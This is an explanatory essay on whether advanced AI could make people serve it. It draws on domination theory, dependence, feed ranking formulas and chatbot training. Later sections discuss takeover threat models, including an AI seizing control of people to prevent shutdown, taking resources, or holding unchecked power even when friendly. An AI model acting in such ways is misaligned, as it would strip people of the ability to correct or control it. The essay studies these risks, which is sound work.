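# Could advanced AI make people serve it? Domination, dependence and the comparison with social media algorithms

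## The question and the argument by analogy

One worry about advanced AI is that people could end up serving it instead of using it for their own ends. A common argument for this worry draws on social media. Platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and X use software to choose what each person sees, and tune it to hold attention. According to the argument, this software already steers human behaviour at scale, and more capable AI could take this further until people in effect work for it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a well-known version of this argument in his book *Human Compatible*. Policy writers also compare AI with social media, usually with smaller fears in mind. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) remarked that a description of social media's early years could pass for one of generative AI today. Belli, who co-founded a machine learning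 ethics team at Twitter, was writing about audits, privacy and business incentives, not servitude.

The answer depends largely on what "serve" means. To serve is to act in a way that advances another's ends, whether one is forced, paid, persuaded or unaware. A waiter serves, and so does someone who forwards a swindler's email without realising it is a scam. Most service is harmless, so the worry must be about something more than service itself, and people who voice it tend to switch between several different concerns.

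Suppose a landlord can end a tenant's lease at a month's notice for any reason. The landlord is kind and has never done this to anyone, but the tenant still thinks twice before complaining about the boiler. This is an example of domination, which means being subject to someone else's power to interfere in your choices, without effective control over how they use it. The tenant is dominated even if the landlord never uses that power. The idea owes most to the philosopher Philip Pettit.

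Dependence means needing something that one could leave or replace only with great difficulty or loss. A nurse who lives in a village without a bus depends on a car to reach the hospital, and giving up the car would mean giving up the job. The nurse is dependent even though the car has no intentions and nobody can use it to control the nurse.

Influence is any change that one party brings about in what another does, believes or wants. It is mere influence when it comes without domination or dependence. For example, a supermarket puts chocolate by the till, and a shopper who came in for milk buys a bar as well. The shop has changed what the shopper did, on purpose and for profit, but the shopper could have walked past without penalty and can buy milk elsewhere tomorrow.

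Dependence and domination can occur together. A mining company that owns the only houses and the only shop in town dominates its workers, who also depend on it. But one occurs without the other often enough to affect the choice of remedy. A new bus route would free the nurse but wouldn't help the tenant, who needs a law against arbitrary eviction.

### How a feed algorithm works

A feed algorithm, which engineers call a recommender system, is software that chooses and orders the posts or videos each user of a platform sees. The companies that run feeds want advertising revenue and users who come back. These goals give the software little guidance in choosing a post, because nobody has a good way to measure how showing one post to one person affects them. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that feeds use engagement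 instead. Engagement is measured use, such as clicks, replies, watch time and return visits. Narayanan uses the word more narrowly, for scores based only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. These scores are very useful to engineers because every post shown yields immediate feedback.

A feed algorithm starts with a pool of candidate posts. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026), Facebook gathers everything a user's friends, pages and groups have shared, leaves out posts flagged for breaking its rules, and uses a lightweight model to cut the pool to about 500. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a parallel process that does much the same with public posts from elsewhere on the platform. X, formerly Twitter, also fills its "For You" feed from two sources, combining recent posts from accounts the user follows with posts from the rest of the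 platform that resemble what the user has engaged with before.

Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to do various things with each candidate. Facebook's inputs include the number of seconds the user spent on status updates over the past 14 days and how often the user scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts in the past week. According to Narayanan, most large systems base their predictions on how similar users engaged with similar posts, so past behaviour is the main input. He estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record covering more than half a million videos. Engineers put very little psychology into the ranking by hand. If a feed exploits some human weakness, it is most likely because the model found a pattern in the data that led it to do so.

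The system then boils the predictions down to one number per post. On X the formula is

score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)),

where P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that the user will take action i, such as liking, replying or reporting. Actions that the company welcomes have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Twitter had already published an earlier formula of this kind, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* called that a first for a major platform.

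*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that works through X's code, gives the weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, and minus 234 for a report. Suppose the model predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 4% chance of liking a political jibe and a 3% chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10. The jibe scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.17, so it ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If the user also has a one-in-2,000 chance of reporting the jibe, its score falls by 234 × 0.0005, or about 0.12, and it ranks below the photo. The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not running totals, so many people were wrong to infer that a single report cancels 468 likes.

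In the last step, X adjusts the scores before ranking the posts. For example, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75%. X then sorts the remaining posts and shows the user about 35 out of a few thousand candidates.

What a platform chooses to predict affects which content spreads. According to Narayanan, YouTube ranked videos until 2012 by how likely people were to click on them, and misleading thumbnails spread until the company switched to expected watch time. He also thinks feeds predict individuals badly. When he wrote, users engaged with fewer than 1% of the posts that most platforms recommended to them, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. He thinks feeds get their power from predicting the behavior of crowds, which they do well.

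### How a chatbot is made

A chatbot is a conversational product built on a large language model, a system trained to produce text. Developers train it in stages to write its own replies, whereas a social media feed selects from things other people have made.

In the first stage, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the piece that really came next a little more probable. Mathematically, the training minimises the average of −log P(next piece | everything before it). To predict well across encyclopedias, novels and computer code, a model has to learn a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet a good assistant. If asked a question, it may well continue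 with more questions, as a page of exam problems would.

The second stage uses human judgement. The developer first trains the model on examples of good answers. Human raters then compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and from many thousands of such choices the developer trains a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score r. A standard method fits the scores so that

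P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, the raters should split evenly between them, and if one scores two points higher, about 88% of the raters should prefer it. The reward model can then replace the raters in training. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning, which means training a system by rewarding the actions that lead to higher scores. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the earlier version of the model, since the reward model only imitates human judgement and some answers score well because of its mistakes.

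Ratings are no longer the only reward, and they are probably not the main one for many skills. A developer can reward a model when its program passes a set of tests or its answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Another AI system can grade answers against written rules. Developers can also collect approval clicks from ordinary users of the product. Rewards for finishing long tasks matter especially for AI agents, which use tools such as a browser, a computer or a payment account to carry out tasks over many steps.

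Unlike X's formula, these rewards are not defined as engagement. Some could still track it closely, since users may approve of the answers that bring them back.

### How many people use them

*Digital 2026 Mid-Year Global Update Report* (Kemp, 2026) counted 5.79 billion social media "user identities" in April 2026, equal to 69.9% of the world's population. Not every identity is a separate person, so the number of people is probably lower. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported that Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes WhatsApp and Messenger, which people use mainly to write to each other, so it overstates how many read a feed.

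Chatbots have fewer users than social media but are growing much faster. Kemp puts active users of generative AI tools at 2.42 billion, up 141% in a year, with the same warning about duplicates. ChatGPT, the largest, had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, according to its maker, OpenAI. It reached a billion weekly users about 44 months after launch, while Facebook took 103 months to reach a billion monthly users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Weekly use is the stricter measure. Companies' own figures deserve some caution, since Google announced 900 million monthly users for its Gemini assistant in May, when the research firm Sensor Tower estimated 662 million. ChatGPT now has more than 100 million paid subscriptions, according to Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out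 Dots Worldwide*. Agents are at an earlier stage. Veiga reports just over 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada for Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in August.

The gap in time spent, as opposed to reach, looks wide, at least in China. According to official figures that Kemp cites, the typical Chinese internet user spends about six minutes a day with generative AI and roughly 45 minutes a day (some 23 hours a month) on long videos. But people bring things to chatbots that they would hardly bring to a feed. In a survey across 54 large economies, 37.8% of AI users said they use it to get advice on problems.

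Some users already have a version of the worry that people could end up serving AI. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, asked more than 80,000 people about their hopes and fears for AI. According to Kemp, 21.9% of them mentioned losing control over decisions or becoming passive. Only 6.7% feared that AI would become uncontrollable or end humanity.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument from social media has five premises.

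1. A system rewarded for engagement has an incentive to change people.
2. Feed algorithms already shape people at scale.
3. The same pressure acts on chatbots and agents.
4. Greater capability makes the influence stronger.
5. Influence of that strength amounts to people serving AI.

If all five hold, and AI keeps growing more capable, people will come to serve it.

Premise 1 is mostly theoretical. A system has an "incentive" to change users if some ways of changing them would raise the score it is rewarded for, even if it has no wish or plan to do so. For example, people who love chess videos click on them reliably, so a system that could turn casual viewers into chess lovers would score better in the long run. Researchers can work out from theory when an objective rewards such changes, but they need evidence to tell whether an actual feed optimizes over a long enough period to find such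 a strategy and has the means to carry it out.

Premise 2 is empirical, and researchers can test it by altering people's feeds and measuring how those people change. Whether it is true depends partly on what counts as shaping. Someone who watches more football because the feed offers more of it has changed a habit. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants, rather than in what they know or are shown, and it is harder to demonstrate. Premise 2 could also be true where premise 1 is false, since a feed might change people as a side effect that does not improve its score.

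Premise 3, which draws the analogy, is also empirical. It concerns how companies train chatbots and earn money from them, and both can change within a year. Belli notes that OpenAI already shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users, and that people tell a chatbot directly what a social media feed would have to infer from their clicks.

Premise 4 is empirical, but part of it is a forecast. Experiments can compare how persuasive today's weaker and stronger models are. The effect a far more capable system could have on someone who talks with it daily for years must be extrapolated from those results.

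No experiment could settle premise 5, because it is a conceptual claim about what it means to serve and when influence becomes something worse. The supermarket influences nearly everyone who walks in, but nobody says that its customers serve it. A critic could accept the first four premises and reject the fifth, arguing that even strong influence is only influence as long as people have exit, the ability to stop using a system without too much hardship, and contestation, the ability to challenge a decision and get it changed. Even if the premise holds, it leaves open whom people would be serving. A company chose the feed's score, so the feed's users arguably serve the company, while an agent might come to pursue ends that nobody chose for it. A person could also doubt every premise about engagement and still fear domination by AI. If an official let software decide who gets housing benefit,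 with no appeal, that would give someone unchecked power over the applicants, even if the software never held their attention.

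## Domination: unchecked power over people

Most philosophers who write about AI and domination take their definition from Philip Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*. According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that three conditions hold:

1. It has the capacity to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

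Interference covers more than force. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these as interference. Misrepresentation includes deception and manipulation, so a system that only shows people words and pictures could in principle interfere with them. He thinks domination is clearly objectionable only when it affects the "basic liberties", the choices people need in order to live well in their society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and managing their own affairs. A colleague who can hide your stapler whenever he likes has some power over you, but not over a basic liberty.

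Pettit calls a decision arbitrary when it rests with the powerful party alone and nothing forces that party to take account of other people's interests as those people see them. Even a wise and generous decision can be arbitrary in this sense, though in everyday English the word means random or unreasonable. The usual remedy is to give people ways to contest decisions. A court that fines a driver for speeding interferes with the driver but doesn't dominate them, because the driver can appeal, the judge has to apply a published law, and voters can replace the politicians who passed it.

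Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, notes that Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", and gives an example of controlled interference. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only on 24 hours' notice. If he asks for a whisky one night and she refuses, she interferes with him, but on terms he set. If she ignored those terms and kept the key for his own good, she would dominate him, even if she was right about his drinking.

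The standard illustration of domination is a slave with a kind owner, who never beats him or gives him an order and lets him spend his days as he pleases. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, this slave is free for as long as the kindness lasts. Pettit and others in the republican tradition (named for ancient Rome, not the American party) say he is not free, because he does what he likes only as long as the owner lets him. Pettit agrees that the slave has more to fear from an owner who is likely to turn cruel, but he thinks the power itself is a separate ground for complaint, however unlikely its use.

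Some philosophers think this stretches the idea of freedom too far. Simpson mentions Matthew Kramer's case of a gentle giant who could overpower anyone but lives as a recluse, foraging and meditating. The giant has unchecked power over his neighbours, but Kramer denies that this makes them less free. Niko Kolodny thinks the real complaint against slavery and caste is subordination, by which he means ranking as someone's inferior. Subordination depends partly on attitudes, so it can disappear if the stronger party neither uses nor endorses the power. Pettit replies with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If subordination were the whole problem, Torvald could solve it without any change in the law, by being full of goodwill and regretting his power.

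This disagreement matters for AI because Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can subordinate one another, which rules out both companies and AIs. On Pettit's view, a company can dominate people because an organised group can have a will of its own.

### The argument that a friendly AI would be our master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined computers getting control and said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many researchers have since asked how to make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, care about human welfare. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues in four steps that succeeding at this would not be enough.

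1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. Whether one party dominates another depends on what it could do to them unchecked, whatever it wants to do.
3. A superintelligence could interfere in human choices and defeat human attempts to stop it.
4. Making it friendly changes what it wants to do, but not what it could do.

It follows that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and make them unfree. Sparrow concludes that anyone who sees a real risk of superintelligence has a strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

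He supports this with what Pettit calls the eyeball test. Where nobody dominates anybody, people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference, even if one is rich and the other poor. People could not do this with a superintelligence, because they would know that they survived only because it let them. They would have reason to pander to it, as dogs do to their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it might react. The test makes the conclusion vivid but adds little independent support, because people would have good reason for this deference only if the AI really had unchecked power, and step 3 already assumes that.

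Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only if those who hold it must listen and others can stop them when they don't. A superintelligence would not meet this condition even if it only did what people wanted, asking them, listening to their deliberations and carrying out their decisions like a good civil service. People could not overthrow it as they can, in the last resort, overthrow a government, so they would depend on its kindness to be heard.

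Designers might be able to guarantee that the AI would never want to act against people. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but the AI could still harm people if it wanted to. In his view, people would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and wonders whether a machine with such limits would be an agent at all. Making the AI's motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of people's interests.

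Pettit's theory may be less strict here than Sparrow suggests. According to Simpson, Pettit accepts that an inner constraint can prevent domination if it is disabling, as a phobia is. A burglar who is too afraid to climb a ladder is no threat to people on the tenth floor, even if he wants to rob them. An AI that was similarly unable to deceive or coerce anyone might also be harmless. Whether engineers can build such an AI, and verify that they have, is a technical question.

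Sparrow's argument depends most on step 3, which he takes from other writers on superintelligence. He calls it an article of faith among them. He says he struggles to form an opinion on whether such machines will ever exist, so he argues only about what would follow if they did and gives no reason to expect them.

### Luck's reply

Luck (2024, *Freedom, AI and God*) argues that Sparrow's argument would also count against wanting God to exist. Luck uses a minimal, philosophical idea of God as an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free being. Such a being would also be good, because it would know what is best and have no irrational urges to get in the way. But it could still interfere in any human choice, and people could not overthrow it and could hardly look it in the eye as an equal. Believers don't usually deny that God is an agent just because God cannot want anything evil, which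 counts against Sparrow's doubt about an AI with built-in limits. Anyone who would like God to exist, believer or not, therefore has to reject some part of Sparrow's argument.

Luck rejects the assumption that people should want to be completely free. In one imagined future, a friendly AI that cannot act against human interests helps people develop technologies that make them decadent and fearful. To protect their luxuries, they destroy or dominate all sentient life in the galaxy. A second future is the same, except that the AI can act against human interests and stops the attack. The second AI dominates humanity, but the second future is clearly better. Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible while leaving room for a dominator that would interfere only when it was right to do so.

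Luck cites parenting as an everyday precedent. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should keep some unchecked power over their children, because removing all of it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. She wants parents to dominate their children as little as they can. Luck wants a superintelligence to treat people the same way.

This reply accepts that a friendly AI would dominate people and disputes only that this would be bad overall. The comparison with God gives less support to that claim, because God is good by definition here, while an AI would be good only if its makers had succeeded. If they had failed, people who could no longer correct the AI would have to live with the failure. Parents aren't a close parallel either, since children grow up and a court can remove them from parents who abuse them. Luck grants that adults differ from children and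 is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

### Whether anyone can escape domination

Luck would give up some freedom from domination in exchange for a better outcome. Simpson argues that nobody could have that freedom anyway. In Pettit's scheme, the state protects citizens from one another, and the citizens protect themselves from the state by being ready to resist it, as a last resort by revolution. But people who are strong enough together to bring down a government can also crush any one of their neighbours. Each person is therefore at the mercy of either a state that the people can't check or the people themselves.

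Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, none strong enough to interfere alone, though any two could do it together. If one is eager to interfere and the other two refuse, the slave is at the mercy of those two, since either could change his mind. If all three are benevolent, interference would take two changes of mind instead of one, but the slave still depends on their goodwill and still has reason to flatter them. Simpson compares this with a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of the Indian caste system, who draws water from a shared well in a village where everyone has come to reject caste. Only his neighbours' convictions protect him, and on Pettit's account that is not enough to make him free. Simpson concludes that freedom has to be compatible with relying on other people's virtue.

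Pettit answers that being under an agent's power is different from facing the possibility that such an agent might form. If a café is full of hostile racists, and each knows that the others would back him up, they dominate the person who walks in. Without that shared knowledge, there is only a risk that a group with power will form. The ability to check a government also doesn't give people the ability to persecute a neighbour. Drivers together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. This answer is fair for strangers on a motorway but less reassuring in a village, where people could form such a plan in minutes.

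If Simpson is right, inner restraint is sometimes enough for freedom, and Sparrow cannot dismiss an AI's friendliness merely because it is inner restraint. Still, a mob has to assemble before it can hurt anyone, while a superintelligence would already be a single agent able to act. No superintelligence exists yet, so people today face only the possibility of coming under its power. If Pettit is right, that possibility should concern them in proportion to how likely it is.

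### The algorithm or the company

A feed algorithm has no will in any ordinary sense, so it's hard to see how anyone could be subject to its will. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) draw this conclusion in *Rule by Automation* and use it to argue that software should take over some decisions from officials. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has power over the people on the street, which gives them a reason to be polite to him that they don't have with a red-light camera.

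Sparks and Jayaram recognise that software can also be a tool of somebody else's power. If a bank uses a program to decide who gets a loan, and customers can neither influence the program nor challenge its decisions, it simply carries out the bankers' will. Sparks and Jayaram think an automated system avoids this problem if the people's representatives adopt it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it uses only factors that everyone could accept. Few commercial feeds come close to meeting these conditions.

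Pettit offers two further tests, although he devised them for people and groups. He counts something as an agent if it can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by how it represents those circumstances. A feed algorithm might barely meet this low standard, because it raises engagement among users with very different tastes by modelling what each will do. But Pettit also requires a dominator to be aware of its power because, he reasons, someone who doesn't know they have the means to interfere isn't really able to. A formula like X's contains no representation of power over anyone, although the executives who set its weights know they have such power.

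Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that both the algorithms and the companies dominate people. One of his examples is a man shopping online for an engagement ring, who uses a private browser window so that ads for rings won't appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Hamilton thinks the advertising algorithm dominates this man because he changes his behaviour for fear of what it will do and cannot control it. But people also carry umbrellas because it might rain, which they cannot control either, and the weather does not dominate them. The shopper's situation is different because a company decided to track him online and could decide to stop.

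Hamilton is more convincing about cases where someone is making the decision. He cites the fear that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, could promote or bury content in ways that harm Americans, who couldn't hold it to account. He also describes how Elon Musk agreed to the Turkish leadership's demands to censor some content on X before an important election, and the people whose posts disappeared had no say in the decision.

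*Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas, 2024) extends the charge to AI in healthcare, finance, the courts and public administration. If such a system wrongly refuses a patient care, the patient may be unable to find work and so lose a basic liberty. Maas is less consistent about who the dominator is. The paper's abstract describes a relation between the AI and the person subject to it, while the body adds the system's developers and deployers. Maas's doctoral dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, identifies the developers as the dominators. The dissertation's account fits best with the paper's definition of domination as a relation between two agents, since Maas does not argue that a hospital's software is an agent.

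If the trouble lay in the software alone, making it more transparent might help a great deal. Maas compares transparency to a dictator explaining when, how and why he will interfere with his subjects. They understand him better, but he can still interfere as he likes. Maas wants laws that give citizens "participation teeth", a formal power to make developers and deployers act on what citizens say. Those laws would have to bind companies and public bodies, because software cannot be fined or voted out.

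Some writers think domination doesn't require a dominator. According to Sparks and Jayaram, Dorothea Gädeke thinks that domination can lie in laws and social arrangements that give some people lower standing than others, whether or not anyone in particular has power over them. Butterick, in *Domination*, an essay by a non-specialist, predicts that an AI could dominate people with no more feeling about them than a tornado has about houses. Living with such an AI might be terrible, but a tornado makes no decisions, and Pettit's account was meant to pick out cases where there are decisions someone could contest.

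### A feed and a chatbot

A feed's owner can bury posts, suspend an account or change what millions of people see without asking users. Little of this affects the basic liberties of somebody who uses the platform to chat about football, but when a journalist or a small shop reaches the public through a single platform, it comes close to power over whether they can speak or trade. Users have a few checks on this power. Hamilton mentions "Not Interested" buttons, Apple's setting that lets people refuse tracking, and the European Union's Digital Services Act.

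Ordering posts is less clearly interference than removing them. A feed that ranks a political jibe above a holiday photo takes no option away, since the user can keep scrolling or visit the friend's page. It would interfere if it manipulated the user's understanding of the options. Hamilton argues that companies dominate users even if feeds have done little harm, because unused power is still power. That reason is sound, but a company's power over beliefs extends only as far as changes to its feed could alter them. Evidence that even large changes have little effect on beliefs would therefore be evidence of little power as well as little harm.

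Users can also delete their accounts, but Hamilton argues that this doesn't free them, for two reasons. First, avoiding Google's data collection would mean giving up email, shared documents and almost the whole internet, even at work. Second, people who leave still have to live under politicians and laws that other users' feeds helped to choose. The first reason is about dependence, which can make a company's power hard to escape, and it fits Google better than TikTok. The second is too broad, since it would also mean that a persuasive newspaper dominates people who never read it. Hamilton accepts that television and newspapers can raise the same problem. A definition this broad is useful only if domination comes in degrees, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says is the generally held view. By that standard, the owner of a feed probably dominates most users slightly and a few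 of them seriously.

A chatbot passes Pettit's test for agency more easily than a feed does. It can make a new plan for a situation that nobody foresaw, and it can describe the effect its words might have on a reader. It could also interfere with a user by deceiving them. Its maker's power to switch it off protects users only if they, or a court acting for them, can get the maker to use that power. Similarly, a foreman whom the factory owner could sack at any moment can still bully the workers if the owner doesn't care.

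The maker's own power is easier to see. Hamilton recounts how Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, and OpenAI blocked his access to end the bid. Hamilton thinks this may have been reasonable. Still, a private company decided on its own who could stand in an election, which is the sort of unchecked power that the example of the kind slave-owner was meant to warn about. The same company could change overnight how ChatGPT answers medical or political questions, and most users would have no way to contest the change.

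### An AI that nobody can switch off

An AI would dominate people, including its former owner, if it pursued goals, knew what it could do to those people and could do it without their being able to stop it. Being impossible to switch off is not enough, since a space probe with a broken radio is beyond anyone's control but can't interfere with anyone. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that certain advanced AI systems have already become centres of power and are no longer only instruments of existing institutions. To dominate people on Pettit's account, such a system would have to hold that power itself, but a company that can still retrain or withdraw its system holds much of it.

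A very powerful AI would not necessarily have power over people. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power over others, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power to act, the ability to get things done. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power, which is that money, energy and technology are useful for almost any goal, is about power to act. One party can gain this kind of power without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures a cancer and becomes rich, for example, also leaves thousands of patients able to do more than before. Someone who argues that people will lose power because AI will gain it, and one party's gain is always another's loss, is using "power" in two senses.

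Power over others doesn't always disempower them. A basketball coach tells the players when to train and where to play, with their consent and for their benefit. Bales uses "domination" only for illegitimate power over others. He thinks AI systems would plausibly have such power if they were capable and numerous enough and controlled armies and economies. They would have it even if they never used it, which is Sparrow's point. Bales spends more time on whether they would use it.

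Bales describes two ways an AI's power to act could disempower people. It might take control of people to prevent them from shutting it down or to use their labour. Or it might take the land, energy and materials that people need without giving them orders. The second danger is greatest if the AI has what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales and can never be fully satisfied. An AI whose only goal is to provide one stock tip within the next minute would have little reason to take over farmland. Even an ambitious AI might do better by trading with people than by fighting them, and Bales considers the case for extreme outcomes speculative.

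He also describes a future in which AI systems run most of the Milky Way and leave people most of the Earth's resources. Humanity would have lost nearly all influence over the course of civilisation, which Bales calls disenfranchisement. Whether it would also live under domination depends on why the AI systems left the Earth alone. If people still had weapons that deterred an attack, they would have a check on the AI systems. If the AI systems left the Earth alone because they cared about human flourishing, humanity would be in the position of the slave with the kind owner.

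## Dependence: needing something one cannot leave

The futures that Bales describes start with AI systems already strong enough to take control. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a Christchurch newspaper, the English writer Samuel Butler described how machines could rise above people without taking anything by force. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that develops far faster than animals do, because people keep and improve the useful ones. People do this for their own benefit, but machines need fuel, repairs and replacement, so every improvement leaves more people spending their lives looking after them. "Day by day we are becoming more subservient to them," he wrote.

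Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, well treated but inferior. The machines would have a reason to be kind, because they would need people as much as people need animals. He argued that if every animal in Great Britain except humans died and foreign trade stopped, a fearful number of people would die, and that machines would be at least as badly off without people. But he added that machines depend on people for the survival of their kind only until they can reproduce by themselves.

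Butler's letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. If readers answered that this was impossible, he wrote, that would prove their servitude had already begun. He was partly joking, as the letter also imagines two steam engines having offspring, but whether people could give up the machines is a serious test of dependence.

Butler returned to the idea in *Erewhon*, his 1872 novel about a country that got rid of its machines after a treatise called "The Book of the Machines" persuaded it to. The treatise's author considers the case for doing nothing. The argument is that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing for less money, and that the change would be so slow that "our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly". People and machines would never want things different enough to fight over, and people would have no reason to fear for their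 happiness as long as they stayed "profitable to the machines". The author finds this argument repulsive but doesn't refute it, and says mainly that he could not bear to think of his descendants being surpassed.

A steam engine has no goals of its own, so the people who stoke it serve its owner or the passengers rather than the engine. But Butler's claim about dependence still holds. People could come under the power of something they had built, without any revolt, if they needed it more and more while it, or its owner, needed them less.

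### What counts as dependence

A person's dependence on something is measured by how much worse off they would be without it, after making the best of the alternatives. People often mean much more than this when they talk about depending on AI. The young adults interviewed for *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) mentioned constant use, handing over tasks, weakening abilities and distress when the chatbot was unavailable. Each of these can occur without the others, and some can occur without dependence in this stricter sense.

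Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work. A driver who follows a navigation app on a familiar route relies on it, but loses only a minute or two if it fails. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how chatbot conversations can disempower their users, similarly says that deferring to an AI's advice isn't a problem in itself, but becomes one if, for example, it leaves the person with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not really their own.

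Loss of skill often makes leaving harder. After ten years with the app, the driver may be unable to get across town without it. Still, most people have lost the skill of lighting a fire without matches or a lighter, and this gives match companies no hold over them, because matches are cheap and every corner shop sells them. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes a theory in which skills fade over years without the user ever noticing the loss. The theory predicts that in advanced cases people experience their need for help as a preference for it, which the paper calls "preference inversion". The paper's navigation example supports only the claim that skills fade.

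Attachment is an emotional tie to a particular thing, such as a widow may feel to her husband's watch even if she doesn't need it to tell the time. Attachment to a companion chatbot can become dependence, because the company controls the chatbot and its memory of the relationship. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on these products, quotes a user who copied old conversations into another account to carry on with the same characters. Another user thought they had only hidden a conversation, but found most of their older chats missing.

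Addiction is compulsive use that continues despite harm, and often despite a wish to stop. It is one source of dependence, because craving makes leaving painful, but most dependence involves no craving. For example, people don't crave a bank account, but someone who lost their only one would struggle to get paid or rent a flat.

### Emerson's rule

The American sociologist Richard Emerson connected dependence to power with a simple rule. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to describing people as powerful in general, as one might describe them as tall. The same person can have power over one neighbour and be at the mercy of another. Power, he argued, belongs to a relation between two parties, and

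P(A over B) = D(B on A),

where P is power and D is dependence. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. B's dependence on A rises with how much B cares about the goals that A can help with, and falls as those goals become easier to reach some other way. The costs of the alternatives count too.

Suppose a small firm uses an AI service for its bookkeeping and customer letters, and the service is worth $10,000 a month to the firm after the subscription fee. If the next best option is worth $9,000, leaving would cost the firm $1,000 a month, so the seller can raise the price or worsen the terms by up to that amount before the firm would be better off leaving. If the next best option is worth only $2,000, that limit rises to $8,000 a month. The service is equally useful in both cases, so usefulness alone is a poor measure of dependence.

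The cost of moving adds to the seller's leverage. If the firm would have to spend $12,000 on retraining staff and transferring records, and spreads this over a year, leaving costs another $1,000 a month. That doubles the seller's leverage in the case with the good alternative. Emerson said only whether each factor raises or lowers dependence and left the exact formula to experiment, so this arithmetic is not his.

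The seller also depends on the firm. Emerson defines A's power advantage as A's power over B minus B's power over A. A seller with a million customers loses little when one paying a few hundred dollars a month leaves, so in the case with the poor alternative its advantage is still close to $8,000. Two parties who depend heavily on each other have great power over each other, but neither has an advantage. Butler's people and machines are in this position as long as the machines need people.

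Emerson illustrates how such a balance can break with the example of two children who are each other's only playmates and take turns choosing the game. A third child then moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know only one of them. The child who now has two playmates needs the old friend less and gradually starts to get their own way, although the old friend has done nothing differently.

The weaker child can restore the balance by caring less about playing, finding other friends, flattering the stronger child into valuing the friendship more, or teaming up with the newcomer. Emerson regards trade unions as an example of teaming up. He distinguishes these four responses from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes their own values so that giving in hurts less. Cost reduction leaves the other party just as powerful and free to make new demands. Preference inversion, if it happens,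 would have the same drawback.

### When dependence is also domination

Domination requires more than leverage. The political theorist Frank Lovett, in his 2010 book *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, defines it as dependence on a social relationship in which somebody else wields arbitrary power. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, divides this account into four conditions. The parties must be in a social relationship, in which what one does depends partly on what the other does. One party must have more power than the other, and that power must be arbitrary. The weaker party must be dependent on the relationship, though leaving it need not be impossible.

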